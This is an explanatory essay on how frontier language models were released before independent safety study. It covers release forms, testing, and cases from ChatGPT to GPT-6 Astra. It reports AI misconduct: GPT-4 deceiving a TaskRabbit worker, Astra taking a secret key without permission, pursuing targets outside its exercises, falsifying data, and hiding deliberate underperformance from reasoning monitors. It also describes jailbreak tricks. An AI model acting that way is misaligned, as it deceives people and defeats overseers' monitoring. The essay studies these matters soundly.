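# The release of powerful language models before their risks had been independently studied

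## What does it mean to release a language model, and what research could come first?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in reply. The American company OpenAI made these models famous when it opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and companies in the United States, China and elsewhere have since released stronger ones. Researchers outside those companies have usually had little or no time to study a model's risks before the public could use it. Critics call such releases irresponsible. Defenders reply that many risks become apparent only when people use a model, and that a competitor would have released something similar anyway. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "release" and "safety research" to mean different things.

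### How companies make a language model

Most software follows instructions written by programmers, but a language model learns its behaviour from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual process. The model is a neural network, made of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During pretraining, the developer feeds the network an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet, and has it predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

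Pretraining yields a model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. To turn it into a product, developers train it further on examples of good answers, reward it for replies that people prefer, and set it maths and programming problems that a computer can mark. They then add other software around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests. Much of the caution users see comes from this later training and software. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filters and use further training to remove much of the caution that remains.

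A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that no person chose. The code mainly sets out how to combine those weights with the input, so reading it does not tell anyone what the model will do. The model's working state while it answers is also hard to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe it as lists of raw numbers, opaque to a human reader. So even the maker finds out what a model does mostly by trying it.

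Smaller models are also a poor guide to larger ones. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that engineers can calculate in advance how accurately a model will predict text overall, because this accuracy improves regularly with size, data and computing power. But particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% at 13 billion weights and 80% at 175 billion. The paper also describes AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on GPT-3. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, so a product that looked narrow gave access to the whole model.

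### Forms of release

A company releases a model when it makes the model available, in any form, to people outside the company. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options from fully closed to fully open. Further along this gradient, outsiders can audit and study more, and the company controls less of what people do with the model. In slightly adapted form the gradient looks like this:

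| Form | What outsiders get | Who can study the model | Can the company withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment (not a release) | Nothing; staff use the model in their own work | The company and anyone it invites in | Yes |
| Selected partners or staged release | Early access for chosen groups, or smaller versions first | The partners, or the public one step at a time | Yes, as long as nobody outside has the weights |
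| Hosted access through an app | A box to type in | Any user, by reading the replies | Yes |
| Hosted access through a programming interface | The same by computer program, sometimes with extra training | Any customer, with many more tests | Yes |
| Open weights | The weights as a download | Anyone with enough computing power, including the model's insides | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | Anyone, including how the data shaped the model | No |

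Outsiders know least about internal deployment. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs, and announces a plan to let evaluators from several outside organisations work at the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

Staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, is meant to leave time for study between the steps. It depends on the weights not leaking early. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Companies can also release one model in two forms at once, as Anthropic did in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to every user and has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while organisations working in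 those fields can apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model.

The main safety argument for hosted access is that the company can correct or withdraw a model that turns out badly. But the company can also change or retire a model while researchers are still studying it, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that nobody can properly replicate a result without lasting access to the same version. They also warn that the safeguards on a commercial product can hide what the underlying model can do.

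Open weights solve both problems for researchers but create others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall the model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use it where no one is monitoring. A company therefore cannot take back the forms of release that independent researchers would find most useful, even if their research finds serious risks.

### Testing by the company itself

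In-house testing can begin while the model is still in training, and staff can examine the weights directly. The company chooses the questions, decides which results to publish, and sets the launch date, when the testing ends.

Part of this work is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Anthropic, for example, rewards people who find ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the reward programmes it ran between April and September 2026. The company wanted an internal method that found at least as much as the hundreds of human participants did together, and in October it said it had met this goal.

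Capability tests, by contrast, measure how much a model can do at its best. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Such a result is not yet a measure of risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that these tests concern what a model can do, and that there is little guidance on using the results to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm.

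A system card is a company's report on the tests and known risks of a model it releases. The September 2026 card, a typical example, covers weapons, hacking, the model's ability to speed up AI research, and the danger of the model acting against its developers' intentions. For the last of these, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Outsiders could not have produced most of this information, and they cannot tell from the card what the company left out.

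### Testing by everyone else

Some outsiders test a model before release under an agreement with the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 this way. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* (METR, 2026) describes the terms. The agreement was unpaid and covered only the model's ability to do AI research. METR worked through a programming interface and received some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

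Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits with worse terms, in which the developer picked and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication. If independent research means study by people whom the developer does not employ and whose conclusions it cannot veto, then a contract with an outside tester does not necessarily produce it. Most outside evaluators also have only "black-box" access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), meaning they can send the model questions and read its outputs but cannot inspect its internal workings. Charnock and colleagues report that the time allowed ranges from less than a week to more than 20 business days.

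Government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, set their own priorities and do not depend on the developer for funding. Where no law compels a company to cooperate, they still need its goodwill to get early access to a model. They may publish their findings, though they have their own reasons to keep results about weapons secret. They also do not necessarily get more time than private evaluators. The institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in 2025.

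Academic researchers choose their own questions and publish without the company's permission. But they are slow, and most can start work only once the model is out. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that evaluated language models. When a publication appeared, the newest model it evaluated had a median age of 474 days. For preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review, the median was 218 days. Of the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

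Faster peer review would not close the gap, because the median model was already 299 days old when a journal received the manuscript. These figures do not measure how long a study takes, since a team may start using a model long after its launch. The sample also leans towards medicine. Academic teams tend to test weaker models than they could. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) found that the models in the median paper were already behind the strongest one available at the time of the evaluation.

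### When is safety research "complete"?

People who say that a company should have finished its safety research before a release can have at least three different things in mind.

They may mean that the company should fix every serious fault it knows about. This is a weak standard, because a company that ran no tests would know of no faults and so would meet it. Even a diligent company will miss some. Ganguli and colleagues write that whole areas of a model's competence may stay unknown until someone happens to supply the right input.

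Passing tests has also become weaker evidence than it was, because models can increasingly tell a test from real use. According to the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI judge score records of its automated behaviour audits, using readings of the model's internal state. In 43% of the records, the judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

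Or they may mean that the company should have answered a fixed list of questions. This is the only one of these standards that a developer can meet by a certain date and an outsider can check. Safety frameworks, in which companies publish rules for which capabilities require which safeguards, work roughly like this, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. The value of this standard depends on which questions are listed and what counts as an answer. A judgement held "with some uncertainty" is enough to meet it. Ziosi and colleagues report a warning from earlier work that catalogues of risk can seem more complete than they are when little data supports them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real-world use.

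The most demanding reading is that scientists should understand the model's behaviour well enough to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. No frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time, meets this standard. *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of Anthropic's interpretability researchers, says of modern language models that "Nobody really knows how they work internally". Those researchers have full access to the weights, and for years their main aim was a complete account of a model's mechanisms. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

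Researchers' partial understanding of models is still growing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that translates a model's internal numbers into readable text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used it to catch cases where the model internally registered that it was being tested but did not write this. Some researchers are more hopeful. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, discusses work by the research company Goodfire suggesting that a model's individual units are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. In one experiment, removing the weakest 92% of the units' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. It is unknown whether this holds for the leading companies' models, because their designs are secret. Even a label for what each unit responds to would not be enough to predict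 what the whole model will do with a new request.

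## How much testing came before the best-known releases?

Among the best-known releases since 2022, GPT-4 probably has the longest documented testing, with about six months of safety work that included more than 50 outside experts. Companies have since added many kinds of tests, but the testing periods that have become public are usually days or weeks long. Some models came out with no safety report, so nobody outside the company could check whether they had been tested.

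| Model | Release | Testing before release | Outside testers | Published on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 30 November 2022 | Not disclosed | None named | A blog post with a list of known faults |
| Bing chatbot (GPT-4) | 7 February 2023 | Not disclosed | None named for Bing itself | Announcements, no system card |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Six months of safety work | More than 50 experts, including the Alignment Research Center | Technical report with system card |
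| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Reportedly one week for the tests of catastrophic risk | More than 100 people, between March and June | Announcement; system card in August |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Not disclosed | None named | Announcement; first model card three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Not disclosed | None named | Announcement; no system card planned |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Reportedly under a week for some testers | Several, including METR and Apollo Research | System card |
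| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Not disclosed | None named | Announcement; model card in August |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | No total given; three days for Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four unnamed firms | System card |

### ChatGPT and the Bing chatbot

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview". It ran on GPT-3.5, although the company had finished training the stronger GPT-4 months earlier. OpenAI warned in the launch post that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and sometimes complied with harmful requests. The company did not disclose how long anyone had tested it. Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board at the time, said in 2024 that the board learned of the launch from Twitter.

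Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur from outside OpenAI, spent two months of 2022 privately testing early versions of GPT-4 for the company, and he ran his old prompts on ChatGPT the day it was released. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast on AI, he recalled that ChatGPT's refusals held up far better than anything he had seen in the test programme. Even so, within days users found many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.

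After ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI collected answers that users had flagged as false and used them to train GPT-4 to make fewer such errors, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and gave access to people from a waiting list. A week later Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, talked to it for two hours. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". The day after Roose published the conversation, Microsoft limited chats to five questions per session, because long sessions could confuse the model.

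Scott's explanation is only partly convincing. Over a two-hour conversation, Roose kept asking the chatbot about its hidden wishes, without special access or technical tricks. A paid tester could have done the same, but only if they had thought to ask those questions.

In June 2024 Roose reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing GPT-4 in India in 2022 without first getting approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied this to The New York Times, then confirmed that it had run small trials that mixed in answers from an early version of the model. It also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand, though it approved them later.

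On 14 March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that the Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 since its launch. The public had therefore been using a form of the model for five weeks before OpenAI published its system card.

### GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts the same month. The company described the next six months as "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", so a good part of the time went into building safeguards and retraining the model. It gave the danger of a race between AI companies as one reason for the wait. On 10 March 2023, four days before the launch, OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on the version that the public received, though they had tested similar versions earlier.

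The outside experts came from fields including chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI picked them for their research or experience. It acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that this probably influenced which risks they looked for. The experts could use early versions with few safeguards and later ones with safeguards still in development.

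The testers found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research on questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons compared with a search engine, with no loss of accuracy. It was most useful to people without scientific training. It also made factual errors that could have delayed an attacker, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Nobody tried to estimate how likely it was that someone would use the model to make a weapon.

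A chemist on the team connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical database and a purchasing tool. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds that were for sale, and the chemist ordered one. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the chemist's home. It is unclear whether the supplier made a mistake or knew that the buyer worked at a university.

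In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain weaknesses in short pieces of code and draft convincing phishing emails, but it did poorly at turning a weakness into a working attack.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources without human help. ARC gave the model a program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get help with a test that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. But in ARC's preliminary experiments, GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own.

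ARC's early results made disaster look unlikely, but they applied only to the versions it had received. ARC could not train them further for the task, and it did not have the final model, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC would need both the final model and the ability to train it before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement" of these abilities, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for that judgement.

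OpenAI reported that GPT-4 complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and produced toxic output 0.73% of the time on a standard test, down from 6.48% for GPT-3.5. It was also fairly open about the other gaps. Jailbreaks still worked, the model still made things up, and OpenAI had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English. The launch version wrote a politely worded hateful sentence about Jews when asked for one that Twitter would not remove. The system card did not cover image input or further training of the model by customers. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing competition as well as safety.

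Two of GPT-4's outside testers said publicly that the testing was not enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* quotes both and compares OpenAI's process with US government guidance. ARC called its own testing so far "insufficient for many reasons" and hoped that evaluations would become more rigorous as models grew more capable. Aviv Ovadya concluded that red teaming "alone is not enough" and wanted companies to help build defences for the institutions a model might damage.

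Neither could cite a standard that OpenAI had failed to meet, because none existed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a framework for managing AI risk that January, in which it told developers to evaluate the costs of failure "regularly" when deciding whether to release a system. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the framework did not define "regularly" or specify how high the costs must be before a developer should withhold a system.

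Labenz gave the most detailed criticism from inside the programme. He described the red team to 80,000 Hours as small and not very engaged. He said many members had expertise in their fields but did not know how to get good results from a language model, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. One reported no improvement over GPT-3, and Labenz was sure this was because of poor prompting. For a while, Labenz wrote about half the posts in the team's channel. His account is compatible with OpenAI's figure of more than 50 experts, which does not show how much work each person did.

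The first version Labenz received would do anything he asked. When he posed as an anti-AI radical and pushed it over several exchanges, it suggested assassination and named targets. A later "Safety" edition was supposed to refuse harmful requests. It refused when he asked outright how to kill as many people as possible, but complied once he added a few words that made it look as though the model had already agreed. OpenAI's team told him they could not reproduce the problem, so he sent screenshots.

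He asked whether OpenAI had set conditions the model must meet before launch, and the team would not tell him. He then consulted people he trusted outside the company, who advised him to speak to a board member. The member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. OpenAI soon removed him from the programme for discussing it with others.

Even the version of GPT-4 without safeguards seemed to Labenz too weak to help with a catastrophe, and he did not conclude that the model was too dangerous to release. He worried that capability was growing faster than control. He later became more favourable towards OpenAI. ChatGPT's refusals impressed him, he learned that Microsoft had done extensive testing of its own, and he came to think he had seen an early stage of a longer effort.

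Labenz kept one of his complaints after this change of mind. He had submitted a prompt that told the model to act as a criminal and trick someone into revealing their mother's maiden name. The red team had found this fault months before release, but OpenAI had not fixed it, and the launch version still complied. Labenz repeated the test after each update and reported the result. A new version first refused in November 2023, but it still complied if he left out the openly criminal wording.

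### Shorter tests and missing reports

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could also listen and speak, in May 2024. That July The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. Employees told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the schedule was tight.

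The one-week figure does not cover all the testing of GPT-4o. When OpenAI published the system card that August, it reported that more than 100 outside red teamers had worked with successive versions from early March to late June. Some of this came before the launch and some after it, when the full voice feature was still unreleased. The week was for the formal tests under OpenAI's safety framework, which were meant to inform the decision to launch. (A faulty update to the same model in April 2025, which made it flatter users, is a separate matter.)

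In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups now had days to do work that had once taken months. Some testers of o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, had less than a week. One of them said that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. A person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

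OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The paper also reported that some tests used earlier versions of a model instead of the one released. OpenAI answered that the earlier versions were basically identical to the final ones. The final version of GPT-4, however, had improvements over the version ARC tested that were relevant to the abilities ARC was testing.

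*Lab Behavior & Industry*, from the EA Crux Project, an online reference on AI risk, puts the reduction in testing time at over 95%, from more than six months for GPT-4 to under a week for o3. The comparison is misleading because the GPT-4 figure covers all the safety work between training and launch, including building safeguards, while the o3 figure is the time some individual testers had. It would be fairer to compare the o3 figure with Labenz's two months, which is still a steep drop.

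In the spring and summer of 2025, three prominent models also launched without a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. When the technology site TechCrunch asked why there was no model card, Google's name for such a report, the company said that the release was "experimental" and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. It also said that it had done safety testing and adversarial red teaming. The "experimental" label did little to limit who could use the model, which Google opened to free users within days of its release. Google published a short card in April that did not mention the company's own safety framework.

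OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 the following month and said that it beat some of the company's existing models at programming. When TechCrunch asked about the missing system card, a spokesperson said that OpenAI did not intend to publish one because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to an excerpt of TechCrunch's report on AllSides. This was partly reasonable, since OpenAI had more capable models and released o3, with a card, two days later. But it also meant that the developer decided which of its models needed a public report.

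A month later OpenAI published a web page of safety results for its models, a step Tom's Guide described in *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The page covers topics such as false statements, harmful content and resistance to jailbreaks, and OpenAI promised to update it periodically. This partly answers the complaint about GPT-4.1, because readers can compare scores over time, but the page doesn't explain methods and remaining risks as a system card should.

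xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly. Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results until a model card appeared in August. For those six weeks the public had only his assurance, with no information about what the tests were or how the model had done.

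### The GPT-6 Astra system card

By 2026 the leading American companies normally published long system cards for their main models, but gaps remained. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after a pause in its training that The Next Web reported in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. The model is a good test of how far the practice has come because OpenAI rated it as more dangerous in one respect than any it had released before.

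Much of the GPT-4 card described what experts had seen when they tried the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists largely of measurements. It covers harmful requests, protections for users under 18, jailbreaks, medical answers, false statements, whether the model stays within its instructions, and whether people can detect when it does not. Other chapters cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, the ability to speed up AI research, and the safeguards OpenAI chose. OpenAI also published the main points separately in its *Safety overview* (2026).

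Astra reached the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. The company's experts told the model to break into a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system, and gave it no hints. Within 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a build of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It broke into the core of the operating system in less than 12 hours.

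Irregular, a private security lab, also tested Astra's hacking ability. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its results alone would have made a weaker case for the "Critical" rating, because the more alarming evidence came from the in-house tests.

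OpenAI tested whether Astra would overstep its instructions by having it redo, in a simulation, the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

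The UK AI Security Institute found more problems when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. All outside systems were simulated. In 60 of 499 runs, the model pursued targets outside the exercise, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code into other people's software. This happened in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute was still investigating whether this explained its behaviour when OpenAI published the results.

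Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, and for two of them it could see the model's written reasoning and run tests in large numbers. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because the time was short and because Astra, at the highest reasoning setting, mentioned in about half of the samples that it might be in a test.

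Apollo's caution matters because Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, reveals less than its predecessor's did, and Astra can control it better. OpenAI relies partly on automated monitors that read this reasoning. In one experiment, OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor given only the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this without being told to, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

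OpenAI released the model anyway, and explained that its alignment tests showed Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. It accepted weaker monitoring because the model behaved better in tests, although one of its outside testers thought that such behaviour proved little. However, the gap between the two models remained when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested. In several experiments, monitors that could also see Astra's actions caught nearly all of its sabotage attempts. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to most outside use of the model with tools.

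Six days after publishing the card on launch day, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable outside those tests. On 22 September it corrected the model's health scores, which had come from a wrongly configured test. The card only summarises the full case for the safeguards, which is in an internal report. OpenAI withheld the rest of the report partly because it could help attackers.

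### Longer, broader or only more pages?

The testing has clearly become broader. In 2023 OpenAI had little to report on whether GPT-4 would exceed its instructions during long tasks, and it did not simulate the model's use by its own staff. For Astra it tested for this behaviour and simulated staff use, and several specialist organisations ran tests that barely existed in 2023. The longer Astra report also includes findings that damage the company's case, such as the decline in monitoring, which OpenAI would probably have left out if it had written the report only for show.

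There is no sign that testing has become longer. OpenAI gave no total for Astra, and the testing times reported for outside testers are short. Apollo had three days, compared with the two months Labenz had with GPT-4.

The length of a testing period matters less than it used to. Labenz typed his prompts by hand, whereas Apollo could run one scenario on Astra 10,000 times. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100, an older AI chip, for one part of its automated search for jailbreaks. Where a good test already exists, a few days of testing may now produce more evidence than months did in 2023.

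Computing power helps less when testers have to design a new experiment to explain a puzzling result. Astra's testers ran out of time for this kind of work. The UK institute found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at solving maths problems without writing out its reasoning, an ability that could help it avoid monitors. But the institute could not complete its tests of whether Astra could use such abilities to get past monitors while carrying out real tasks.

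## What is the argument that these releases were irresponsible?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before the UK AI Security Institute had finished all its experiments, and admitted at the time that it would probably miss some kinds of deliberate deception if the model tried them. The argument that such decisions are irresponsible has several steps, though critics often treat the conclusion as obvious. People who reject it usually dispute only one or two of the steps.

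### The steps of the argument

1. Releasing a language model exposes people to risks they did not agree to.
2. When the company released the model, nobody knew how large those risks were.
3. More research before the release could have reduced this uncertainty.
4. The company could have waited for the research at a bearable cost.
5. It is irresponsible to expose people to a risk of unknown size without their agreement if you could have learned more first at a bearable cost.

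Therefore the release was irresponsible.

Critics seldom state the last premise because it seems obvious, but the conclusion does not follow without it. It is a purely moral claim. Whether anyone knew the size of the risk, and whether research could have narrowed it down, are questions of fact. The other two premises are partly factual and partly moral. It is a fact that a release affects certain people, but what counts as their agreement is a moral question. Economists could estimate the losses from a delay, but they could not settle whether those losses are bearable, partly because some of them fall on people who would have benefited from the model sooner.

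The claim about exposure is the easiest to support. GPT-4 could draft convincing phishing emails, and their recipients may never have used the model or accepted OpenAI's terms.

The companies largely concede that they do not know the size of the risk. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that there was "no assurance" its safeguards would prove adequate, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Lawyers write disclosures to investors to cover everything that might go wrong, so this is weak evidence on its own. But Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, wrote the same year that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He was talking about AI in general, and no one has published a comparable figure for a single release.

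Risks can also be more or less unknown. Even without safeguards, GPT-4 seemed to Labenz too weak to help cause a catastrophe, and ChatGPT ran on a weaker model. So in 2022 there was some reason to think the worst outcome was limited and the uncertainty was mostly about smaller harms, such as fraud and false statements. Nobody could say this of Astra, given its hacking ability. The argument is therefore stronger against the recent releases than against ChatGPT's, although companies also tested the recent models more broadly.

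Defenders usually dispute the premise about research by pointing to what developers learn from use, and the premise about waiting by pointing to competitors. The history of GPT-4 gives the critics some support on both points. The testers found faults before the launch, and OpenAI spent six months on safety work without any obvious damage to its business.

According to this argument, whether a release was irresponsible depends on what the company knew or could have found out at the time. A release may have been irresponsible even if it caused no disaster, just as a driver who runs a red light is reckless even if the junction turns out to be empty. A release that caused harm may not have been irresponsible if no reasonable amount of research would have revealed the danger.

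Critics who call a release irresponsible may mean that the company deployed a system nobody understands, that it experimented on the public without consent, or that it started a race. One of these charges can be true when another is false. For example, a company that understood its model perfectly could still start a race by releasing it.

### Deploying a system nobody understands

On 2 April 2023, less than three weeks after the release of GPT-4, Stuart Russell wrote in The Guardian that reasonable people might find it irresponsible to deploy a system around the world when its internal principles are unknown and it may or may not be pursuing goals of its own. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. He had asked Sébastien Bubeck, who led a Microsoft study of GPT-4, whether the model had such goals, and Bubeck had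 no idea. Russell concluded that governments must step in if the companies refuse to see the risks, according to his research centre's summary of the article (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm*, 2023). In May, CNN (2023) reported Russell's view that nobody could tell whether large language models were safe, because nobody truly understood how they worked.

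The argument is most convincing when one compares language models with other dangerous products. An engineer who understands steel can calculate whether a bridge will hold a load it has never carried. Nobody can calculate how a language model will behave in a situation it hasn't been tested in, and the public will try far more situations than its testers did. If a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, a fault that occurs once in a million conversations will appear about 100 times a day, and a tester who runs 10,000 conversations will probably miss it.

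Russell was also defending an open letter he had signed, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The letter described AI labs as locked in a race to build and deploy "digital minds" that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It proposed that companies develop powerful systems only once they had good reason to be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and that systems with larger potential effects require more confidence.

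The letter asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported on it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company made Stable Diffusion. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. This makes his signature less impressive but doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

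The letter's signatories complained about deployment as well as development, but the pause they proposed applied to training the next generation of models. They did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, though people often remember the letter as a protest against that model's release. Two days after the letter made headlines, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect systems already on the market.

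The six-month pause that the letter requested also did not suit its complaint. Six months would not have been enough to understand GPT-4, since more than three years later nobody fully understands such models. If developers must understand a model before releasing it, the letter should have asked for a ban of unknown length. Six months makes more sense if the aim is the justified confidence that the signatories also mentioned, because developers could have used the time for tests and safeguards.

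A better-supported version of the complaint is that companies and governments put too little effort into studying the risks. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, put the share of publications at about 2% the same year.

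These figures make it more plausible that research could have reduced the uncertainty, because a neglected field probably has useful questions that nobody has tried to answer. They show less about any particular release, because they leave out companies' unpublished work and count a paper on a small, obsolete model the same as one on GPT-4. Gabashvili found that academic evaluations usually appear more than a year after the model does, which suggests that more papers alone would not have helped a company decide whether to launch. Researchers would also have needed access before the release.

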